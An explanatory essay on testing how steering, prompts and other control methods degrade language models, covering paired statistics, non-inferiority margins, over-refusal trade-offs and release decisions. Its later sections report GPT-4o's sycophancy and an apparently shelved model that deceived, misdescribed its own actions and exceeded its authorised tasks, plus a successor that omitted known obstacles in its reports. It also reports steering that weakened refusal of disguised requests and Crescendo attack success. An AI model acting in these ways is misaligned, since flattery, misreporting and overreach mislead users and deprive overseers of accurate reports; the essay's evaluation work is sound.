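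The original model is worth running twice, because two runs show how much of any later difference could be noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors can make a model answer differently on different hardware, or when the computer processes a request alongside different requests. They cite earlier work in which such effects shifted reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%.

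The next baseline is the original model with a plain prompt asking for the target behaviour. If an instruction to answer nurses' harmless questions works as well as steering and does less damage, there is no reason to steer. The developer should try several wordings, because a prompt that barely changes the behaviour (as happened with Llama-70B in the Auto Steer comparison) is a weak baseline.

Another version of the model should go through the same procedure for a different purpose, as the cold-trained models did in the warmth study. For steering, this could mean adding a random vector of the same length, to show whether the damage comes from the vector's length or its direction.

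The developer should then test the control method at several strengths, including at least one above the planned setting, because losses can grow suddenly. The strength that looks best needs a second test on fresh questions, since its first result may be partly luck.

Chance also affects the results when the developer builds the control method. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two ways of shrinking a model, both of which use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In 5 of 8 comparisons, using a different sample reversed which method scored higher. Steering vectors and fine-tuned models also depend on the examples used to build them, so it makes sense to build each one more than once, with different examples.

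Finally, the developer should compare methods at equal levels of the target behaviour. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows how. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data, which raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it more inclined to make things up.

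The researchers tried two remedies. One steered the finished model away from hallucination. The other, preventative steering, pushed the activations towards hallucination during training, so that training changed the weights less in that direction, and removed the push afterwards. For each remedy, they found the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100. At those strengths, the model steered after training answered 37% of the new-fact questions correctly, compared with 79% for the model steered during training. The strengths were 2.0 and 1.25, so at the same strength the two remedies would have controlled hallucination to different degrees.

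### The tasks to include

General tests such as MMLU and GSM8K can reveal broad damage, but only if the original model scores well enough for a drop to be measurable. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, the unsteered Gemma-2B scored 0% on GSM8K and 29% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Its GSM8K score stayed at 0% under all five steering methods, so the test could not detect any damage to its arithmetic. A test on which the original model gets nearly everything right may also be too easy to reveal a modest loss.

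Tasks close to the target behaviour can reveal losses that general tests miss. In the fact-learning experiment, preventative steering fully preserved MMLU accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new facts, which the training was meant to teach, from 93% to 79%. For the nurses' model, the close tasks would include medical questions that it used to answer correctly and dangerous medical requests that it should still refuse.

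The developer also needs tasks that resemble actual use. A nurse may paste in a patient's notes, mention being exhausted and then ask three follow-up questions, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. The warm models' largest losses came when users added personal remarks and false beliefs, and these losses did not show up on most standard benchmarks. A sample of real requests, with personal details removed, is the best source of tasks if the developer has one. The developer should report results for specialist groups separately and, if the product includes a filter, score both the model alone and the filtered product.

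### Scoring the answers

Each response should go into one of four groups: correct, wrong, refused or unreadable. The developer can then count how many questions moved between groups, such as from correct to refused.

The rule for extracting answers from responses can affect a benchmark score more than the control method does. Singh rescored one model's GSM8K responses with a different rule, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Goyal and Daumé report that Gemma-2B often gave the right arithmetic answer in a format that the scoring program did not accept. When they scored the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered versions performed about equally. Reporting both a strict and a lenient score shows how much of a loss comes from formatting.

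Refusals need to be measured just as carefully. Goyal and Daumé count a reply as compliant if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I am sorry, I can not", so nonsense counts as compliance. One of their methods cut Qwen-7B's MMLU score from 62% to 33% and made its text far less fluent, but compliance on harmless requests rose by 4 points, so the model appeared more helpful.

Many studies use a language model as the judge, and a developer can work out what the judge's mistakes do to the result. Suppose it accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If accuracy really falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the measured fall is

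$$(s-f)(p_0-p_1).$$

With $s$ at 95% and $f$ at 10%, a true loss of 10 points is measured as 8.5. That error is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers in a plain style but only 90% of those in a warm style. A model that is right 80% of the time would then appear to lose 4 points just by changing its tone.

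People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions on each version, without knowing which version wrote which answer. A hundred answers per version is a weak check, because a measured error rate of 10% would still be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. A judge can also miss subtle problems. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a model judge that failed to flag some training examples that encouraged flattery or fabrication.

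Benchmarks contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model may gain a mark by getting worse. When comparing two versions of a model, it is most useful to check by hand the questions marked right for one version and wrong for the other, because only these affect the difference in scores. If the marks differ on 10% of a 1,550-question test, that means checking about 155 questions. Checking a smaller sample of the rest would help catch cases where the scoring program wrongly gave both versions the same mark.

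### Why safety needs another test

A control method can weaken a model's safeguards even when the method's purpose is harmless and the model's exam scores don't fall. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity to check. *General* specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its abilities on unrelated tasks. *Control* specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. For example, if a developer reduces over-refusal, the model should still refuse harmful requests. *Robust* specificity means that this related behaviour persists under unusual conditions, such as prompts written to get around refusals.

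They tested five ways of steering four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. The examples used to fit each method included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the models would not learn to answer everything. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Steering method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Harmful requests handled safely | Disguised harmful requests handled safely |
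|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score, %) | 84 | 55 | 97 | 55 |
| Average difference in activations (change, points) | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Direction from a classifier | +10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Direction trained on good answers | +4 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1, which combines the last two ideas | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| PartialOR, which avoids the direction for justified refusals | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

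Four of the five methods left the safety score within 4 points of its original level on plainly harmful requests, but all five lowered it by at least 19 points on disguised ones. The other three models also became less safe on disguised requests, by 5 to 18 points depending on the model and method. A developer who had tested only plainly harmful requests would have missed most of the decline.

Goyal and Daumé found that, in one of the Qwen models, disguised harmful requests produced activations close to those of harmless requests. They suggest that this is why steering towards answering harmless requests also affected the disguised ones. They found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely more on a supplied document. The models still answered well from memory when there was no document, but irrelevant documents misled them more often.

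The paper's conclusion that general ability largely survived is less secure. Two methods lowered Llama's MMLU score by 7 and 8 points, which the paper reports as not statistically significant. A difference that large on 500 questions would normally be significant, so the paper may have used a stricter test or one based on the variation between its three runs. In either case, a non-significant result is not evidence that no ability was lost.

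*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering made models much easier or much harder to trick into harmful answers, depending on the behaviour they were steered towards. The paper attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions involved in refusal.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects more widely, using 17 datasets on seven subjects: harmfulness, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They applied five steering methods to three models to increase harmful answers, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. Reasoning scores barely changed. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed much more, and some scores worsened by as much as 76%.

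Some side effects would have been hard to guess. Steering Llama to stop contradicting the text in its prompt made it more likely to give harmful answers and to agree with prejudiced statements, even though the steering was conditional. Steering against hallucination also moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

The finding about reasoning comes from two multiple-choice tests, so it is narrower than it sounds. In their standard set-up, Siu and colleagues also excluded steering settings that changed the model's behaviour too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Language models assigned several of the other scores.

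To sum up the side effects, they use a measure they call entanglement. If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$, $y'_d$ is the steered score and $D$ is the set of datasets outside the target subject, entanglement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}(y'_d-y_d)^2}.$$

Entanglement is convenient for comparing methods but unsafe as a test for release. It counts an improvement the same as an equal amount of harm, and its averaging hides damage concentrated in a few datasets. A 20-point fall on one of 12 datasets, with no change on the others, gives an entanglement of only 5.8 points, so a developer still has to look at the result for each dataset.

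### How many questions to ask

When two versions answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends mainly on how often they disagree. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original gets right, $c$ the number that only the controlled version gets right, and $n$ the total. The measured loss is $\delta=(b-c)/n$ and the disagreement rate is $d=(b+c)/n$. The standard error of the loss is

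$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured loss.

Suppose two versions of a model are tested on 171 questions, the number that Sprejer and colleagues used in the Auto Steer comparison, and their results differ on 10% of the questions with no net difference in score. The standard error is 2.4 points and the interval is about ±4.7 points. If the developer treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would be ±10.6 points for models that get half the questions right. Kübler and colleagues point out that this mistake can make a real loss look like chance.

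A test of 171 questions is too small to show whether a small loss is real. Suppose the controlled version gets 12 questions wrong that the original got right, and 5 right that the original got wrong, a net loss of 4.1 points. If control were equally likely to break or fix an answer, a split at least that bad would still occur about 7% of the time. But the 20-point loss that Sprejer and colleagues measured on Llama-8B is much too large to be chance. Even if the two versions disagreed on 40% of questions, the confidence interval around the loss would extend only about 9 points either side.

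Showing that a loss is small takes many more questions than detecting a large one. Let $m$ be the largest loss the developer will accept. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a version whose true loss is $m$, and an 80% chance (the power of the test) of accepting one with no true loss. Adapting Singh's formula, the number of questions is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{m^2}.$$

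The two constants come from the normal distribution, for the 5% and the 80%. With 10% disagreement and an acceptable loss of 2 points, the answer is about 1,550 questions. Other values give these numbers:

| Largest acceptable loss | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,183 | 12,366 | 18,548 |
| 2 points | 1,546 | 3,092 | 4,637 |
| 3 points | 687 | 1,374 | 2,061 |
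| 5 points | 248 | 495 | 742 |

Halving the acceptable loss quadruples the number of questions needed. The numbers also hold only if the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1 point and the limit is 2, the test must distinguish values only 1 point apart, so it needs about 6,200 questions at 10% disagreement.

Singh presents the formula as a test of equivalence, which requires ruling out a gain of more than $m$ as well as a loss. With 1,550 questions, such a test has only about 60% power, and reaching 80% would take about 2,140. A developer who would be happy with a gain needs only the one-sided test, which rules out a loss of more than $m$.

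The disagreement rate, which can never be lower than the net loss, has to come from a pilot test. In Singh's data on compressed models, the typical rate was 14% on MMLU, which implies 2,164 questions for a 2-point limit, and 7.7% on GSM8K, which implies 1,184. Control methods will often cause more disagreement than compression because they are meant to change behaviour rather than preserve it.

The disagreement rate is also worth reporting. Singh compared two compressed versions of a Qwen model whose GSM8K scores were only 0.58 points apart, yet they disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. A user who depends on particular answers would notice such a change.

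Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions on which versions of a model are unlikely to disagree, and found a way to cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This is sensible for detecting damage from compression but riskier for testing a control method, because a model may answer a question correctly after compression but get it wrong when it adopts a warmer tone.

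Testing several tasks further increases the number of questions each test needs. If a version with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. To restore the overall chance to 80%, each test would need about 2,800 questions, assuming 10% disagreement and a 2-point limit.

### Related questions and repeated responses

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests such as DROP ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP for Anthropic's models. Similarly, asking the same 171 questions under 14 behaviours produces 2,394 answers that are not independent.

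A model may also answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several responses to each question reduces this noise. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, taking two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. Further responses can't bring the total cut above two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the randomness of the model's output to get steadier scores, since this changes the model being tested and can even increase the variance.

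Using pairing and averaging together can make a small test much more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst uses neither method. Using either one lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Sampling many responses to each question does not make up for a narrow choice of questions. The hallucination score in the fact-learning experiment came from 200 responses to only 20 questions, so it may be accurate for those questions but a poor guide to others.

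### Fixing the acceptable loss first

A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss a developer will accept, fixed before testing. Medical trials use the same idea, since a cheaper or gentler treatment may be worth adopting if it is not much less effective than the usual one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers set a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Since the whole interval lay below 8, they accepted the gentler treatment as non-inferior.

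A developer can apply the same rule to a controlled model. If the upper end of the interval for the loss is below the margin, the model passes. If the whole interval is above the margin, the loss is too large. If the interval includes the margin, the test was too small to decide. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying the margin to a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. The margin for a model that checks drug doses should be much smaller than for one that suggests film titles.

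The rule is also stricter when the accepted error rate is lower. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods, uses a 2-point margin registered in advance and allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a method, half the rate assumed above. At 10% disagreement, the lower rate raises the number of questions required from about 1,550 to about 1,960.

Few developers seem to follow these rules. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

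A dispute over Anthropic's persona vectors shows why the order matters. Persona vectors are steering directions for character traits such as flattery or malice. Anthropic wrote that preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities", as measured by MMLU. A reader questioned this, citing the paper's results for the "evil" trait. The reader estimated that steering at a strength of 1 lowered the evil score from about 90 to about 50, but also lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to about 50%.

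These are approximate readings from a graph, but an error of two or three points would still leave a loss of at least five. Anthropic also said that steering the model after training had made it "less intelligent", and preventative steering could be much better than that and still cause a loss of 8 points. We can't settle afterwards whether 8 points counts as "little", because Anthropic's post gave no margin. The method might have passed with a margin of 10 points, but it would have failed with a margin of 2.

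Another reader asked one of the researchers what preventative steering does when the training data are harmless. The researcher described a preliminary experiment on correct medical advice, in which the model scored 72.4% on MMLU before training, 68.8% after ordinary training and 72.3% after training with preventative steering. Steering therefore seems to have done no harm in that experiment. The score with steering was 3.5 points higher than after ordinary training but 0.1 points lower than before training, so the baseline needs to be chosen in advance, as well as the margin.

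That reply does not answer the first reader, whose objection was about data that made the model malicious. The follow-up experiments supported the result on harmless data, but their write-up again called the effect on MMLU negligible without stating a margin. It also called the side effects of preventative steering minor, although accuracy on the new facts had fallen by 14 points.

A margin chosen after the results are known can still be useful if the researchers disclose that timing. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation steering in models that use software tools, reports that five differences all fell within a margin of 7 points in either direction. It calls this result exploratory because a reviewer suggested the margin after the researchers had seen the main results.

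Another option is to report the smallest margin the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of whether models can describe their own workings. With 171 questions, 10% disagreement and no measured loss, that margin would be about 4 points. Readers can then see how large a loss the test can rule out and decide whether that is good enough. A developer about to release a model still has to decide how much loss is acceptable, and is more likely to decide honestly before seeing the score.

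### What tests before release can miss

Rare failures are hard to find with any test of practical size. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 1,550 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.19%, at 95% confidence, or about 1,900 mistakes in a million similar requests. Tests that concentrate on risky situations can find more of these failures, but the failure rates they produce do not apply to ordinary use.

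People who want harmful answers will adapt to the safeguards they meet, but a fixed set of disguised requests tests a model only against known tricks. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning a steering method on such requests may not protect the model against new tricks.

A developer may test the steered model alone and then release it with a system prompt, a filter and different hardware, any of which could change the results. The final test should therefore use the complete product. A developer can get closer to real conditions by running the new version on a copy of live traffic without showing users its answers, as Anthropic did with its newer filter. But users cannot react to answers they never see, so the developer learns little about how a long conversation would develop.

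## How release decisions should use the measurements

A developer may end up with half a dozen versions of a model, each better than the others at something, so test results alone don't determine which version to release, if any. The procedure below sets the limits first, for the same reason that researchers set a non-inferiority margin before a test.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Before testing, write down the behaviour the product must show and the largest acceptable loss on each kind of task, with separate limits for any group of users who could lose much more than the average.
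2. After testing, drop every version that misses a limit and every version that another one beats on all the measures.
3. Choose among the remaining versions by what the product is for, who will use it and how much harm a bad answer could do.
4. Release the chosen version to a few users first, having decided what would make you stop and how you would go back.
5. Test again when the model, the control method or the way people use the product changes.

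The second step sometimes makes the choice easy. In the Auto Steer comparison, for example, adding a prompt to the steering improved every score for Llama-8B. More often, each version is better on some scores, and the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

### Phi-3 Mini as a worked example

In the refusal experiment on Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues measured refusals of safe and unsafe prompts for every control method, so we can estimate refusals for a product that receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe. The estimate assumes that the model refuses each kind as often as it did on the Wild Guard test. The last column compares each method with the uncontrolled model.

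| Control method | Unsafe requests refused (of 100) | Safe requests refused (of 9,900) | Extra safe refusals per extra unsafe refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 597 | – |
| System prompt | 70 | 1,792 | 107 |
| System prompt and attention steering | 92 | 5,584 | 150 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 91 | 4,022 | 106 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96 | 6,768 | 164 |
| Feature clamped to 12 on flagged prompts only | 86 | 901 | 11 |

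Clamping the feature to 10 makes the model refuse about 32 more unsafe requests and 3,425 more safe ones, or 106 safe requests for each unsafe one. The system prompt adds far fewer refusals of both kinds, but its ratio is almost identical, at 107, so the two methods are about equally efficient on refusals alone.

The rate of 164 for a clamp of 12 looks only moderately worse because it is an average over the whole increase from no steering. Going from 10 to 12 stops about 5 more unsafe requests and turns away 2,745 more safe ones, or about 511 safe refusals for each additional unsafe request stopped. A developer should judge each increase in strength by the additional unsafe and safe requests it turns away.

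The loss also includes wrong answers. At a clamp of 10, the model would still answer about 5,880 of the safe requests. If its accuracy on them fell by as much as it did on MMLU, about 600 more of those answers would be wrong. For each unsafe request stopped, there would be roughly 19 more wrong answers in addition to the 106 refusals.

Suppose the developer requires the model to refuse at least 85% of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard and accepts a loss of up to 3 points each on MMLU and GSM8K. The model refuses too few unsafe prompts with no controls or with only the system prompt. Attention steering and both constant clamps reduce accuracy too much. Only steering on flagged prompts passes, with 85.9% of unsafe prompts refused, a loss of 2.6 points on MMLU and a small gain on GSM8K. The refusal and MMLU results are close to the limits, so the developer would need confidence intervals before relying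 on them. If the required refusal rate were 90%, no method would pass, and the developer would have to find a better one, hold the model back or openly change the standard.

Dropping versions that another beats on every measure would not have helped. Attention steering refuses far more safe prompts than a clamp of 10 and scores lower on both MMLU and GSM8K, but this rule would keep it because it refuses 0.95 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it makes sense to decide in advance which differences to treat as ties. Adding measures makes it even less likely that one version will beat another on all of them. On TruthfulQA, for example, attention steering scored 63.8% and a clamp of 10 scored 60.1%.

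### How the answer changes with traffic and harm

Real traffic will not contain exactly one unsafe request in a hundred. Let $u$ be the unsafe share of requests, $\Delta_u$ the increase in the refusal rate for unsafe requests and $\Delta_s$ the increase for safe ones. The number of extra safe refusals per extra unsafe refusal is

$$R=\frac{1-u}{u}\cdot\frac{\Delta_s}{\Delta_u}.$$

The second fraction comes from the tests and the first depends on who uses the product. The table gives $R$ for four unsafe shares.

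| Unsafe share of requests | System prompt | Clamp 10 | Going from clamp 10 to 12 | Clamp 12 on flagged prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,079 | 1,069 | 5,159 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 107 | 106 | 511 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 46 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |

A tool that summarises a company's own documents may be near the top of the table, and a free public service popular with attackers may be further down, so a control method that is sensible for one could be absurd for the other. The developer can estimate $u$ by having people label a random sample of requests, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If 50 out of 5,000 sampled requests are unsafe, the true share could plausibly be from 0.7% to 1.3%, which puts $R$ for a clamp of 10 between about 83 and 147.

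The other missing quantity is $H$, the harm prevented by refusing one more unsafe request, measured in wrongly refused safe requests. Leaving accuracy aside, a control method is worth using when $H$ is greater than $R$. If one request in a hundred is unsafe and $H$ is 200, a clamp of 10 is better than no control, but raising it to 12 is not worthwhile. If $H$ is 1,000, raising it to 12 is also worthwhile.

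The best choice changes again if the developer can steer only on flagged prompts. Switching from that method to a constant clamp of 10 would mean refusing about 657 more safe requests for each extra unsafe request refused, while switching to a clamp of 12 would mean refusing only about 580 more. A clamp of 10 is therefore never the best choice by this measure. If $H$ is below 580, the developer should steer only on flagged prompts, and if it is higher, the developer should use a constant clamp of 12. This comparison doesn't account for how the model handles the questions it still answers, which could change the result.

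$H$ should include only harm that the refusal prevents, which is little if the person can find the same text with a search engine or get it by rewording the request. $H$ also varies between unsafe requests. A benchmark may count both an insulting limerick and a working recipe for a nerve agent as unsafe, although the recipe could do far more harm.

All these figures come from benchmark prompts, which do not represent real traffic. One Wild Guard prompt, written in the roundabout style of a jailbreak, asks the model to speak as a marine biologist working for Greenpeace. Ordinary users rarely write like that, so a model would probably refuse far fewer of their harmless requests. Real unsafe requests may be easier or harder to recognise than those in the benchmark.

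The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking. On XSTest, the uncontrolled model already refuses 90.5% of unsafe prompts, which leaves little room for improvement. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, XSTest's refusal rates give about 554 refusals of safe requests for each extra refusal of an unsafe one with the system prompt, and about 977 with a clamp of 10, so the system prompt now looks much better. The clamp's figure depends on a gain of only 1.5 percentage points in unsafe refusals, which could be chance. A developer should use these calculations to learn which quantities matter, then repeat them with refusal rates from its own product.

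### A safety minimum or a balance throughout

People who accept these numbers can still disagree about how to use them. On one view, a developer must meet a minimum level of safety, whatever the effect on capability, and may compare capability only among the versions that meet it. On the other view, the developer should weigh benefit against harm for every version, and no level of safety is required in itself.

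OpenAI's training of GPT-5 is close to the first view. It uses a method called safe-completions, which OpenAI says aims to "maximize helpfulness subject to the safety policy's constraints", so the model isn't limited to either answering or refusing. A model trained this way can keep to a firm limit on harm without refusing often. It may, for example, answer a biology question in general terms but leave out details that would help someone cause harm. OpenAI reports better safety than with refusal training, especially on requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

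The case for a minimum is strongest when the possible harm is severe and hard to estimate. The calculation above needs a value for $H$, and for help with a biological weapon a developer could defend almost any value, including one that permits the launch. Most of the people who would suffer are also not the customers who benefit. If the developer sets the minimum months before a launch, it is harder to drop in the final week, and outsiders can check whether the model met it.

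However, setting a minimum involves a value judgement, even if nobody states it. Suppose a developer requires Phi-3 Mini to refuse 95% of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard. Only a constant clamp of 12 meets this requirement. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, the developer in effect accepts refusing 511 more safe requests for each of the last few unsafe ones, along with an MMLU score of 36%. Few people would agree to this if they saw it written out. Refusals can also do harm, for example when a nurse needs an answer about a dose. And if the safe version performs badly enough, users may switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Ouyang and colleagues worried that the alignment tax would create this incentive.

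Whether a model meets a minimum also depends on the test. Phi-3 Mini without steering would have met a 90% requirement on XSTest, but it refused only 58% of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard. An average over different harms can also be misleading. With the system prompt, the Crescendo attack succeeded in 97% of attempts to get help with Molotov cocktails but only 8% of attempts to get malware. The exact gap is as doubtful as the other Crescendo results, but it illustrates why a developer might want a separate minimum for each serious harm.

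The disagreement depends mostly on whether anyone can put a believable upper limit on the harm from one bad answer. Where that is possible, as with rude jokes and clumsy legal summaries, weighing harm against lost capability gives better results than a fixed minimum standard. A minimum is safer for help with mass-casualty weapons, because no one can put a believable limit on that harm. A developer can set minimums for the few severe harms and weigh everything else, including the choice between versions that meet the minimums. It has to measure the loss of capability in both cases, if only to notice when a minimum is set at an unreasonable level.

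### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two decisions by OpenAI show how companies have used test results. The first concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

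OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of real users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

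The company then had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI says that the A/B test lacked the right signals, possibly because the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learnt to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its advice had improved. Developers should therefore be suspicious of any measure that was also part of the training.

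The GPT‑4o update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It flattered them and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A problem that affected one user in a thousand could therefore have reached half a million people in a week.

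OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to do complex work in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex with less human supervision, but shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. There is less public evidence for this case, and most of it comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal.

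Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports an improvement that customers would notice: the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Persistence and overreach are closely related in a model that works alone, since both involve carrying on when something is in the way. Jain said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," which fits the idea of weighing safety against capability throughout, but also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which fits a minimum safety standard.

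Neither OpenAI's account of GPT-4o nor these reports on GPT-6.1 name the person or committee that made the final decision. This matters because limits fixed in advance work only if somebody has the authority to enforce them against the people who want to launch.

In 2025 the numbers supported release and the doubts were based on impressions, whereas in 2026 the tests themselves showed a decline. That made GPT-6.1 easier to judge, though shelving a flagship model the day before the company's annual developer conference must have been hard commercially. Holding back GPT-6.1 is at least consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

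OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a short pause, with their internet access cut off. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card, which found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The page headed "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to be about this.

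OpenAI released a model with a weakness in honest reporting less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1 partly because of its reporting. That may be reasonable, since the weakness could be much milder than GPT-6.1's, and an omission is not always as bad as a false statement. But readers can judge this only if they know how large a decline OpenAI had decided to accept and how large each model's decline was.

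### Releasing in stages and testing again

A small first release limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. OpenAI said its approach to GPT-5.6 was to start conservatively and improve the product with what it learns from real use. It took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

A release stage has to be large enough to show the problem. A developer needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. Somebody also has to recognise the fault when it appears. The GPT-4o update went through a small first stage, but OpenAI was watching for signs that users liked the model. A better plan would have included reading a sample of conversations in which users described a risky decision or a grievance, and checking whether the new version agreed with them more often than the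 old one.

The rollback procedure also needs testing. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o took a day, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service. Switching off a filter or removing a prompt would usually be quicker.

Control methods need to be tested again after three kinds of change, all of which have affected OpenAI's products. One is a change to the model while the control method stays the same. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises customers who move to GPT-6.2 to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the new model already gives shorter answers than earlier ones. If customers keep an instruction that cut padding from the old model's answers, it might now cut useful content.

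Customers can also change the control method after the developer has tested it. When a user's intention is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for approval. The guide offers customers a prompt that tells the model to continue on reasonable, reversible assumptions and to ask only when the scope changes substantially, a decision belongs to the user or the model is blocked. The model should still check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Each customer can therefore set the balance between persisting and asking permission, which OpenAI had found was wrong in GPT-6.1. A customer that adopts the prompt should test how often the model then exceeds its task, because OpenAI may have tested a more cautious set-up.

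The way people use a model can also change while the model and the control method stay the same. OpenAI says that by 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its work. Developers could not have detected that change from old test results. Every few months, a developer could compare the subjects in a sample of current requests with those in the test set, and write new questions where the two differ.

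### Objections to measuring before release

Testing a control before applying it can delay protection when a model is already in use. If the model is giving people dangerous help, its developer should not wait for the results of 1,550 exam questions before adding a filter. The developer can apply a quick control first and measure it while it is running, as OpenAI could have done with the system prompt it changed that Sunday night. The measurements then help the developer decide whether to keep the control, weaken it or replace it. When a model is still unreleased, testing delays its release but not the protection of the public. Customers may lose several weeks' access, but that is usually easier to accept than the harm the testing may prevent.

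A more worrying objection is that measured losses become excuses to remove safeguards. A loss of 10 points on MMLU is much easier to report than the number of people a refusal protected. The GPT-4o decision supports this objection, because OpenAI gave good user-approval numbers more weight than a concern that nobody had measured. The company has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good.

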